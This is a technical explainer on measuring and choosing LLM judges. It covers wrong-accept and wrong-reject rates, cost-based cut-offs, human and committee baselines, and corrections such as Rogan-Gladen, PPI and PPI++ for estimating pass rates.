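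Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge before training. The judge scores either answers that the untrained model gives consistently or a sample that someone has confirmed as correct, and we count its rejections by type of question. With confirmed answers, this is W broken down by type. If the judge rejects most of the correct answers for one type, the trained model will probably stop answering questions of that type. The experiments covered only short factual questions, so it is unclear whether the same happens with longer, open-ended answers.

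## Deciding whether the judge is good enough

Whether a judge's error rates are low enough depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, how well a human reviewer does on the same items, and how many of the judge's rejections are correct when the share of unacceptable items matches real use. For example, a C of 10% may be excellent for filtering training data but far too high for screening medical advice.

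### What the mistakes cost

The expected cost of a judge's mistakes, per item, is

π × C × (cost of accepting a bad item) + (1 − π) × W × (cost of rejecting a good one).

Suppose accepting a bad item costs $10 and rejecting a good one costs $1. For the judge in the running example, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.4 × $10 + 0.9 × 0.03 × $1, or about 43 cents per item. Accepting everything would cost $1.00 per item and rejecting everything 90 cents, so the judge is worth using. If accepting a bad item cost $25 instead, the judge's mistakes would cost $1.03 per item, more than the 90 cents for rejecting everything.

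People often can't put a number on the harm from a wrong accept or a wrong reject, but to choose between judges they only need to know how many times worse one is than the other. The two safety judges from Collot and colleagues, which evaluated the same 1,000 items, illustrate this.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations accepted, out of 83 | 20 | 36 |
| Acceptable items rejected, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
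| C | 24.1% | 43.4% |
| W | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% |

B has the higher raw agreement and A has the higher balanced accuracy. Compared with B, A avoids 16 wrong acceptances but makes 64 more wrong rejections. A is therefore cheaper only if accepting a bad item costs more than 64/16, or four, times as much as rejecting a good one. Including the two options that need no judge gives the full range:

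| Cost of accepting a bad item, in wrong rejections | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Accept everything |
| 1.5 to 4 | Judge B |
| 4 to 39 | Judge A |
| Above 39 | Reject everything |

Both summary figures depend on an unstated assumption about how bad a wrong acceptance is relative to a wrong rejection. Raw agreement weights the two mistakes equally, which is why accepting everything scores highest on it here. Balanced accuracy gives C and W equal weight, which is equivalent to assuming that a wrong acceptance is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a wrong rejection. That ratio is about 11 with 83 violations in 1,000 items, and it would be 999 if π were 0.1%.

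The break-even ratio also depends on π. If A and B had the same C and W on traffic with only 1% violations, A would be the better choice only at a ratio above 36, because it would have many more good items to reject wrongly. The calculation should use the π of the items the judge will review in practice.

### Balanced accuracy and comparisons between models

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for a particular purpose, which is choosing a judge that will compare how often different models misbehave. If a share x of a model's outputs are violations, the judge flags a share

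y = (1 − C)x + W(1 − x).

When the true rule-breaking rates of two models differ by Δx, the shares of their outputs that the judge flags differ by (1 − C − W)Δx. The factor 1 − C − W is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. J is 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B. If one model breaks the rules in 20% of its outputs and another in 10%, the flagged shares differ by 6.1 percentage points with Judge A and 4.9 with Judge B.

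To test this, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Each judge rated five models, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. The table shows how often each measure picked that judge and how much ranking accuracy its picks lost on average.

| Measure used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
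|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (mean of the two F1 scores) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Raw agreement | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The advantage over raw agreement grew when violations were rare in the labelled set. However, the simulated judges had error rates drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, so many were no better than guessing. Real candidate judges usually have more similar error rates.

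J also leaves out the noise that wrong rejections add. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, B needs about 10% more outputs than A to detect a difference between true violation rates of 10% and 20% with the same reliability. But if the true rates are 1% and 2%, A needs about 10% more outputs than B, even though A has higher balanced accuracy. At such low rates, most of A's flags are false, which makes the small difference between the models harder to detect. The simulated models had violation rates spread evenly between 1% and 50%, so the simulation provides little evidence about this case.

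Balanced accuracy is a sensible default for comparing models when violations aren't very rare. When each verdict decides what happens to an item, as in a filter or a release check, the consequences of each kind of error should take priority. For example, Collot and colleagues note that a safety team that needs to catch nearly every violation may prefer a judge with lower balanced accuracy. They also point out that J preserves differences between models only if the judge has the same error rates on every model. A judge that favours models from its own family can distort the comparison, whatever its balanced accuracy.

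### Choosing a cut-off

If the judge returns a score, a stricter cut-off lowers C and raises W. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the cut-off with the highest J, using labelled data separate from the test set. This cut-off has the lowest cost only when the cost ratio is (1 − π)/π.

We can instead compare neighbouring cut-offs by cost. The next table takes the four cut-offs Yue and Vance tested on a judge of short factual answers, and applies their C and W to 1,000 items, 10% of them unacceptable.

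| Accept if the score is above | Bad items accepted | Good items rejected | Extra good items rejected per extra bad item caught | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 49 | 117 | – | 0.38 |
| 0.798 | 18 | 234 | 3.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.940 | 6 | 378 | 12 | 0.52 |
| 0.982 | 2 | 504 | 32 | 0.42 |

Moving from the first cut-off to the second catches 31 more bad items and loses 117 more good ones, or 3.8 for each bad item caught. That is worthwhile if accepting a bad item is more than 3.8 times as bad as rejecting a good one. Moving to the last cut-off loses 32 more good items for each additional bad one caught. If accepting a bad item is 20 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best choice is 0.940, even though 0.798 has the highest J.

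A cut-off that suits one version of a model may not suit the next. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on its four-point scale, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 3 or 4 to 82% of the papers in the main sample, and Claude Opus 5.5 to only 12%. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews. On another 57 papers, the two Claude versions' acceptance rates differed by 44 points, but they ranked the papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 between the percentiles they assigned.

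Telling the models what share of papers to accept didn't help. When the prompt said that roughly the top 30% should receive a 3 or 4, Opus 5.5 still gave those scores to 12% of papers, while Opus 4.6's share rose to 92%. Guo concludes that each new model version needs its threshold checked against human decisions. Different models can also apply different thresholds to the same label. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six LLM reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and the share each rated "weak accept" or higher ranged from 7% to 99%. The conference accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions.

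A coarse scale can also leave no useful cut-off to choose. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers in Guo's main sample. On papers with known decisions, it rated a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 49% of the time (counting ties as half), which is no better than chance. When Guo asked the same model for each paper's percentile among all submissions, the figure rose to 66%. Asking for a finer score is worth trying before giving up on a judge.

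### How well a human reviewer does

A judge with a C of 20% may do at least as well as the people it would replace, even though that score sounds poor. We can check this by scoring a single human reviewer against the same reference labels we use for the judge.

Comparing the judge with a human reviewer is fair only if that reviewer's own verdicts are left out of the reference. Suppose three reviewers and a judge are each right 80% of the time, independently. Each reviewer agrees with the majority vote of the three on 84% of items, but the judge agrees with it on only 74%. The judge appears ten points worse than equally accurate reviewers because each reviewer's own verdict counts toward the majority.

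We can avoid this by leaving one reviewer out and using the others as the reference. Suppose three reviewers label 500 items, and the second and third agree on 470 of them, rejecting 40 and accepting 430.

| Compared with the other two reviewers | C | W |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 10/40 = 25% | 13/430 = 3% |
| Judge | 8/40 = 20% | 26/430 = 6% |

The judge catches two more bad items than the first reviewer but rejects 13 more good ones. Its mistakes do less total harm than this reviewer's if a wrong acceptance is more than 6.5 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Repeating the calculation with each reviewer left out in turn shows how much reviewers differ. The earlier cautions about noisy labels and small counts also apply here.

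A judge that will replace a panel of reviewers should be compared with a panel. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues check their LLM's estimates of how common violations are against the majority vote of three people. They launch the measurement for a policy only if the LLM and human results differ by an amount within the limits set for that policy. They report decision quality comparable to human review, with labelling about 15 times as fast and more than 10 times cheaper. Savings on that scale can justify using a slightly worse judge, as long as someone decides in advance how large a drop in quality is acceptable.

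Reporting how well the human reviewers agree with each other also helps readers interpret a judge's score that might otherwise look low. In *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts rated 226 points from reviews of seven conference submissions. Agreement between the experts and the model was 0.624, slightly higher than the 0.597 among the experts themselves.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the leave-one-out comparison into a yes-or-no decision. The test needs at least three human annotators and a random sample of 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

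1. Leave one annotator out. On each item, compare how well the judge and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count in both shares.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper and easier the judge is to use.
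4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

With three annotators and accept or reject verdicts, the judge and the left-out annotator tie on most items. One does better than the other only when their verdicts differ and the other two annotators agree with each other. Suppose that, in a sample of 100 items, the judge does better on eight and the annotator does better on eight. With an ε of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.007. If the result is the same for all three annotators, the judge passes.

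With an ε of 0, the same judge would fail because it would have to be significantly better than the annotators. A judge that is exactly as good as the annotators can also fail if there are too few items. With 50 items and a split of four to four, the p-value is 0.04, which isn't low enough after correcting for three tests.

Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of LLM and prompt passed. This standard is generous because the best of many combinations, when chosen on the test set, will benefit from luck.

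A more serious problem arises when unacceptable items are rare. Suppose π is 5% and each annotator is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. A judge that accepts everything will lose to an annotator on about four items in 100, all unacceptable, and win on about four good items that the annotator wrongly rejected. With an ε of 0.1, this judge will usually pass against all three annotators, even though its C is 100%.

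The average advantage probability, which Calderon and colleagues propose for comparing judges, has the same weakness. It is the chance that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. For the accept-everything judge it is about 96%, because ties count in the judge's favour. Their appendix offers a modified test for unbalanced labels. For accept or reject decisions, we can also compare the judge with annotators separately on the items that the other annotators rejected and the items they accepted. The accept-everything judge would then lose on almost every item the others rejected.

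### Peer review, where people often disagree

The human baseline can be low, as it is in conference peer review. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of those papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. In both years, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

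We can treat the first committee as the reference and the second as the judge. If the 2021 disagreements were evenly split, papers accepted by only the first committee made up about 11.5% of all papers, and so did papers accepted by only the second. Since that was half of what each committee accepted, each accepted about 23% of all papers. The second committee's W would then be 50%, and its C would be 11.5/77, or 15%. An LLM with these error rates would agree with a committee as often as another committee does, even though the rates look poor.

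Individual reviewers agree even less. Among 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 with three reviews, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.44 on a sample of 99 papers, compared with 0.23 for a single human on the same papers. The interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.42, so the model probably ranks papers at least as well as a third reviewer. But the same model favoured only 12% of papers, so it would reject many that people would accept, even though it meets the human baseline for ranking. The baseline should therefore include a comparison of C and W as well as a correlation.

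Even if a judge matches one human reviewer, several copies or variants of it may not replace several reviewers. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026) compared eight LLMs from different families with the human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Each LLM's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did. Together, the eight LLMs were only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

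The likely reason is that the LLMs made similar mistakes. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Suppose everyone's errors are equally large, with a correlation of 0.15 between humans and 0.40 between LLMs. Averaging the scores of eight LLMs then reduces the error as much as averaging the scores of 2.6 humans, and no number of LLMs would reduce it more than 3.4 humans would.

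The eight LLMs together also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) explains that this measure gives no credit for problems that only the LLMs noticed, so it doesn't show that their reviews were worse overall. Letting the models read each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together but not closer to the human ones. When nine LLMs made the final decision in a further experiment, all nine contradicted the conference on 11.2% of papers after reading LLM reviews and on 5.8% after reading the human reviews. None of the six remedies tested, including more varied models, both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

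King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-written reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure of review quality they could construct. But a judge that writes better reviews than people could still make unreliable accept or reject decisions, because its threshold for acceptance could be too high or too low.

### When unacceptable items are very rare

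A judge can have low error rates and still be wrong in most of its rejections. Suppose π is 0.1%, C is 0% and W is 1%. Among 100,000 items, the judge correctly rejects all 100 bad ones and wrongly rejects 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 100 of its 1,099 rejections, about 9%, are correct.

In general, the share of rejections that are right is

π(1 − C) / (π(1 − C) + (1 − π)W).

When bad items are this rare, W matters far more than C. Lowering W from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of rejections that are correct from 9% to 50%, and lowering it to 0.01% raises the share to 91%. Raising C from 0% to 20% with W still at 1% only lowers the share from 9% to 7%. Dobi and colleagues adjust their prompts accordingly, minimising wrong flags as long as the LLM still catches enough violations.

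For 90% of rejections to be right in this example, W has to be about 0.011% or less. Even if the judge made no wrong rejections, we would need about 27,000 items labeled acceptable to show this with 95% confidence. It is much easier to use the judge on real traffic for a while and have people check a sample of what it rejects.

Whether 9% is too low depends on what happens to the rejected items. If the judge is filtering training data, losing 1% of the good examples hardly matters. If people read every rejected item, they have to read 11 to find one real problem. That may still be worthwhile, because without the judge they would have to read 1,000. The same judge is unusable if the system suspends a customer's account after each rejection.

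In peer review, acceptable items are the rarer class, so the baseline is to reject everything. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested five ways of having LLMs rate or compare papers. At the real acceptance rate, no configuration did better than this baseline. One configuration had a kappa of 0.27 on a stratified sample but only 0.08 on the full population. The paper attributes this drop to a difference in the spread of the papers' underlying scores, not to a change in the share of acceptable papers. A test set with too many clear cases can therefore make a judge look better than it will be in use, even after we adjust for the real π.

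### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, had this problem. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe the company's 21 LLM evaluators. Each looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or a cut-off response. Analysts review the flagged responses and decide whether the product needs to change. Over six months, the evaluators flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second LLM judge re-examined the flagged failures and did not confirm 94% of them.

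The team made three changes. It chose the judge model separately for each evaluator. It rewrote many of the criteria so that a response fails only for a clear or pervasive problem. For most evaluators, it also ran the judge three to five times and flagged a response only if it failed every run.

The team compared the old and new versions on 2,482 synthetic test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
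| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The number of wrong flags fell from 3,978 to 45. With 21 evaluators and 2,482 cases, there were about 52,000 verdicts, nearly all of them on acceptable responses. W therefore fell from roughly 7.6% to 0.09%.

The direction of this change is clear, but the exact figures are less certain. The team checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. It also tuned the new settings on the same cases it used to test them. The paper describes one evaluator's 20 flags as wrong in the text but correct in a table caption. The text must be right, because counting another 20 flags as correct would push the total above the 43 confirmed failures.

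The improvement may also be smaller on real traffic. Rohlfs and colleagues built synthetic cases because the failures are too rare in production to measure directly. If failures were ten times rarer than in the test cases and the error rates stayed the same, only about 9% of the new flags would be correct.

The table doesn't provide C because nobody labelled the test cases that the evaluators passed. To check that the evaluators hadn't become too lenient, the team created 570 responses with planted failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. The new versions of the evaluators caught all 570. Even for failures like these, the 95% interval for C extends up to 4.6% for the evaluator with 79 cases and 26.5% for the one with 12.

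The set can't show how the changes affected less obvious failures, because the team designed the planted failures to be unambiguous and removed borderline cases. The new criteria, by design, make many of the evaluators pass borderline responses. Thirteen of the 21 evaluators also caught all their planted failures before the changes, so they had no room to improve, and there was little chance of noticing a small decline.

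Requiring a unanimous verdict also reduces the detection of subtle failures much more than obvious ones. If each run has a 99% chance of catching an obvious failure and an 80% chance of catching a subtle one, five independent runs will all catch the obvious failure 95% of the time and the subtle one only 33% of the time. Repeated runs tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss is probably smaller, but it can't be measured using planted failures that every run catches.

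Rohlfs and colleagues state that the set doesn't measure how many real failures the evaluators miss. They consider the trade-off right for this use, because analysts' time is scarce and other safeguards protect students directly, but wrong for a system that blocks harmful content as it appears. The next step for such a system would be to label a sample of the responses that only some runs marked as failures, since MagicSchool already records them separately.

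### Fixed thresholds

A rule of thumb is to accept a judge if it is right on at least 90% of unacceptable items and at least 90% of acceptable ones. This is better than requiring 90% raw agreement, because a judge that accepts everything can't pass. But the effects of a judge that only just passes, with C and W both at 10%, depend heavily on π.

| π | Rejections that are right | Unacceptable share of accepted items | Cost ratios at which the judge beats both accepting and rejecting everything |
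|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.11 to 9 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 1 to 81 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.11% | 11 to 891 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 111 to 8,991 |

The cost ratio is again how many times worse it is to accept a bad item than to reject a good one. At a π of 0.1%, a judge that passes the 90% rule is worse than no judge unless the cost ratio is above 111. The rule can also be too strict. By the earlier estimate, a NeurIPS committee would fail both parts of it if the other committee's decisions were the reference.

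A threshold based on the judge's task is more useful. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 items a week, 1% of them are unacceptable, and its staff can read 300 rejected items. If its human reviewers have a C of 20%, the judge should catch at least 80 of the 100 bad items. The staff could then read up to 220 wrongly rejected items out of the 9,900 good ones, so W can be at most 2.2%. A judge with a C of 20% and a W of 2% meets both requirements, rejecting about 278 items in total, but fails the 90% rule. A judge with a C and a W of 10% would pass that rule but reject about 1,080 items, more than three times as many as the staff can read.

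A measured rate that just meets a threshold is weak evidence that the judge is good enough, because the rate's confidence interval extends past the threshold. If a C above 10% would be unacceptable, the upper end of its confidence interval should be below 10%.

The judge also has to keep meeting the threshold after launch. *Discord Channel Fetcher with Thread Support*, a page on Hamel Husain's site, quotes advice from the course on evaluating AI products that he teaches with Shreya Shankar. The advice is to label a few new items regularly, for example every week, recalculate both error rates each time, and check that their confidence intervals are still narrow enough. If π is 1%, however, 20 random items a week will include only one unacceptable item every five weeks on average. A weekly check on C therefore needs to oversample suspicious items and apply the weights described earlier.

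## Using the two rates to correct a reported pass rate

A system's pass rate is often reported as the share of its outputs that a judge accepts, which can differ from the share that is acceptable. In the running example, the judge accepts 91.3% of the items, while humans accept 90%. These figures are close only because the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel out. If humans accepted only half the items, the same judge would accept 68.5%.

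### From accepted share to acceptable share

The judge accepts a share 1 − W of the acceptable items, which make up 1 − π of the total, and a share C of the unacceptable ones, which make up π. So

accepted share = (1 − π)(1 − W) + πC.

We can rearrange this as C + (1 − π)(1 − C − W) and solve for 1 − π, the acceptable share:

acceptable share = (accepted share − C)/(1 − C − W).

In the running example, the corrected pass rate is (0.913 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40 − 0.03) = 0.513/0.57, or 90%. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results.

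The next table shows what this judge would report without the correction.

| Truly acceptable | Judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 68.5% |
| 70% | 79.9% |
| 90% | 91.3% |
| 93% | 93.0% |
| 99% | 96.4% |

The accepted share is right only when the acceptable share is C/(C + W), here 93%, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are then equal in number. The accepted share is too high if the acceptable share is below 93%, and too low if it is above. Judging more items would not help, because the error is not due to chance.

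### When C + W is close to 1

The correction divides by 1 − C − W, which is Youden's J, so it multiplies any error in the accepted share by 1/J. If the accepted share is off by 1 point by chance, the corrected figure is off by 1.8 points when J is 0.57 and by 10 points when J is 0.1. When C + W equals 1, the judge accepts good and bad items at the same rate. The accepted share then equals C for any value of π, so it can't be used to estimate how many items are acceptable.

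Errors in C and W also affect the corrected share. In the running example, an error in W has a larger effect because there are nine times as many acceptable items as unacceptable ones. Measuring W as 5% instead of 3% would change the corrected share from 90% to 93.3%, while measuring C as 42% instead of 40% would change it only to 89.6%.

The formula can also return an impossible answer, such as a corrected share of 102% if the judge accepted 98% of a new batch. A judge with a W of 3% can't accept more than 97% of items in the long run, so chance has affected one of the figures or the measured rates don't apply to the new items.

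### An interval for the corrected share

A corrected pass rate is uncertain because of the limited number of judged items and because C and W are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine these sources in one interval. If the judge accepts a share a of n new items, and people have separately labelled m_U unacceptable and m_A acceptable items to measure C and W, the standard error of the corrected share is

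√(a(1 − a)/n + π²C(1 − C)/m_U + (1 − π)²W(1 − W)/m_A) / (1 − C − W).

The published interval also includes small adjustments that improve it for small samples, such as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to each class's counts.

Suppose we estimate C and W from the 1,000 labelled items in the running example, and the judge accepts 9,130 of 10,000 new items. The corrected interval runs from 87.3% to 92.6%. An ordinary interval that treats the judge's verdicts as correct runs from 90.7% to 91.9%, which excludes the true 90%. Judging a million new items would narrow the corrected interval only from 5.3 points to 4.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimates of C and W.

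Lee and colleagues tested the interval in a simulation with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, split equally between the classes. The judge had a C of 30% and a W of 10%. They set the true share of acceptable items to 21 values from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 repetitions at each. The ordinary interval almost never contained the true share, except at a few values. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every value.

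An equal split is usually not the best use of the labels. When both error rates are low, the shortest interval comes from labelling the two classes in roughly the ratio

m_U/m_A = ((1 − a)/a) × √(C/W).

For the running example, this ratio is about 0.35, so 400 labels should cover about 100 unacceptable and 300 acceptable items. If the judge has rated plenty of items, the standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 for an equal split.

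Since C and W are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot set, for example ten items from each class, and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the classes. Ten items per class give only a very rough estimate of the ratio, and the budget doesn't include the extra labelling needed to find enough unacceptable items.

### Prediction-powered inference

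Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the pass rate without using C or W:

1. Run the judge on the human-labelled items and on a much larger set of unlabelled ones.
2. On the labelled items, subtract the share the judge accepted from the share the humans accepted.
3. Add this difference to the share of unlabelled items that the judge accepted.

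In the running example, the difference is 90% − 91.3%, or −1.3 points. If the judge accepts 92% of the unlabelled items, the PPI estimate is 90.7%.

A refined version, PPI++, puts less weight on a poor judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

estimate = share humans accepted + λ × (judge's accepted share on new items − judge's accepted share on labelled items).

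PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest standard error. Ordinary PPI sets λ to 1, and setting λ to 0 ignores the judge and uses only the human labels. Fiedler also shows that setting λ to 1/(1 − C − W) gives the Rogan-Gladen correction. All four methods therefore start from the human labels and differ only in how much the judge's verdicts on new items can change the estimate.

This choice matters most when the new items differ from the labelled ones. The next table uses the 1,000 labelled items from the running example, where π is 10%. The third column shows how many direct human labels would be as precise as each method with unlimited judge verdicts, assuming the new items have the same mix as the labelled ones. The last column applies each method to a new batch in which half the items are unacceptable, C and W are unchanged, and the judge accepts 68.5% of the items.

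| Method | λ | 1,000 labels are worth | Estimate when 50% is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 1,000 | 90% |
| PPI++ | 0.65 | 1,580 | 75% |
| PPI | 1 | 1,350 | 67% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.75 | 580 | 50% |

PPI requires the average difference between human and judge verdicts to be the same for labelled and unlabelled items. That difference is (1 − π)W − πC, so it usually changes when π does. Rogan-Gladen requires only C and W to stay the same. Of the four methods, only Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer for the new batch, but it is the least precise when the mix hasn't changed.

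Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where 50% of the new items were acceptable and the acceptable share of the labelled items ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed.

Balanced test sets can cause the same mistake. If half of the labelled items are unacceptable, humans accept 50% and this judge accepts 68.5%. PPI subtracts that 18.5-point difference from the 91.3% the judge accepts in ordinary use, which gives an estimate of 72.8% when the true share is 90%. PPI and PPI++ are therefore better when the labelled items are a random sample of the items we want to describe, while Rogan-Gladen is better when they come from a balanced set or an earlier batch with a different π.

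Neither approach is reliable if the judge's error rates change. Suppose π is still 10% but the unacceptable items are harder to recognise, so C rises from 40% to 60%. The judge then accepts 93.3% of items, while the true pass rate is 90%. PPI gives 92.0%, but Rogan-Gladen gives 93.5%, which is slightly worse than the uncorrected rate.

C and W can change with the mix of item types even if the judge doesn't. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's pass rate and then combining the results. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in modelling judges of systems that look up documents before answering. Preliminary analyses did not support the assumption that the verdict on the documents depends only on whether the search succeeded, and the verdict on the answer only on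 whether the answer is correct. The paper's model instead lets both verdicts depend on whether the search succeeded, whether the system declined to answer and whether the answer was correct.

### Using the same rates for several models

Because Rogan-Gladen allows π to change, evaluators can save labels by measuring C and W on one model's outputs and using them to correct other models' pass rates. However, even a small difference in the judge's error rates across models can create a false difference between their corrected pass rates.

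Suppose 80% of the outputs from model A and model B are acceptable. The judge accepts 40% of each model's unacceptable outputs (C), but it rejects 3% of A's acceptable outputs and 13% of B's (W), perhaps because B writes in an unusual style. It therefore accepts 85.6% of A's outputs and 77.6% of B's. If we correct both pass rates using the C and W measured on A, we get 80% for A and 66% for B. The correction widens the false difference between the models from 8 points to 14.

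Fiedler found this problem in real data when comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject benchmark. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
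| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates and twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly more accurate than Qwen, but Rogan-Gladen with shared rates estimated that it was 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, where its verdicts were almost uninformative. Using separate rates for each model avoided a confidently wrong estimate, but the interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the difference.

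Comparing J between the models would have revealed a problem with sharing rates in biology, where the interval for the difference excluded zero, but not in mathematics, where the interval included zero and shared rates still produced a confident but false advantage for Qwen. Fiedler therefore treats a stable J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing rates.

Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested when each model can have its own labels and the judge is reasonably good. A report of a corrected comparison should include the method used, whether the models shared labels, and C, W and J with intervals for each model. If J is low, the report should make a weaker claim, because switching to whichever method gives the best-looking result does not solve the problem.

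### When direct human evaluation is better

If people have to label items anyway, they could label a random sample of the system's outputs and report the share they find acceptable. In the running example, 1,000 labels give an estimate of 90%, with an interval of about 88% to 92%. That is narrower than the corrected interval of 87.3% to 92.6%, which used the same 1,000 labels and another 10,000 verdicts from the judge.

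Whether Rogan-Gladen is more precise than direct labelling depends on φ, the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. If the labels come from a random sample and the judge can evaluate unlimited items, each label used in Rogan-Gladen gives as much precision as φ²/(1 − φ²) labels used directly. Rogan-Gladen is therefore more precise only if φ is above about 0.71. In the running example φ is 0.61, so direct labelling is more precise.

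Lee and colleagues state the equivalent condition in terms of the judge's error rates. When C and W are equal, it gives these ranges:

| C and W | Rogan-Gladen is more precise if the acceptable share is |
|---|---|
| 15% each | never |
| 10% each | between 17% and 83% |
| 5% each | between 6% and 94% |
| 2% each | between 2% and 98% |

Even a judge with error rates of 5% is therefore worse than direct labelling if 95% of outputs are acceptable.

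Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None of the judges met the condition when estimating how often people preferred Alpaca-13B to its opponents, so using the same human labels directly would have been more precise. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini did meet the condition when estimating GPT-4's win rate, which suggests that the task matters as well as the judge.

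The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena, but it also added uncertainty, which sometimes outweighed the benefit. The researchers ranked six models in 100 random splits of the data, using 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's error rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the corrected win rates gave the right order in 37 splits and the uncorrected ones in none. With GPT-4.1, the correction lowered the number of correct rankings from 86 to 46. When the researchers used 40% of the votes to measure GPT-4.1's error rates, the correction raised the number from 61 to 75.

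These results apply to Rogan-Gladen, which gives up precision to allow for a change in π. If the labelled items are a random sample of the items being evaluated, PPI++ can still improve on direct labelling when φ is below 0.71, although the improvement has a limit.

### Why a weak judge can at most double the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that with PPI++ each human label is worth at most

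1/(1 − φ²)

direct labels, however many items the judge reads. No other unbiased method can do better if it uses only the human and judge verdicts and has to learn the judge's error rates from the labelled items. For the running example, the limit is 1.58.

They also proved that φ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's raw agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true pass rate, which is the raw agreement a judge would get by accepting everything. In that range, a judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

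This situation is likely when a new model is better than its judge and judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge works out each answer for itself and gets 85% right. If the judge's C and W are both 15%, φ² is about 0.26, and using the judge makes 1,000 human labels worth at most about 1,350. The doubling limit may not apply when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

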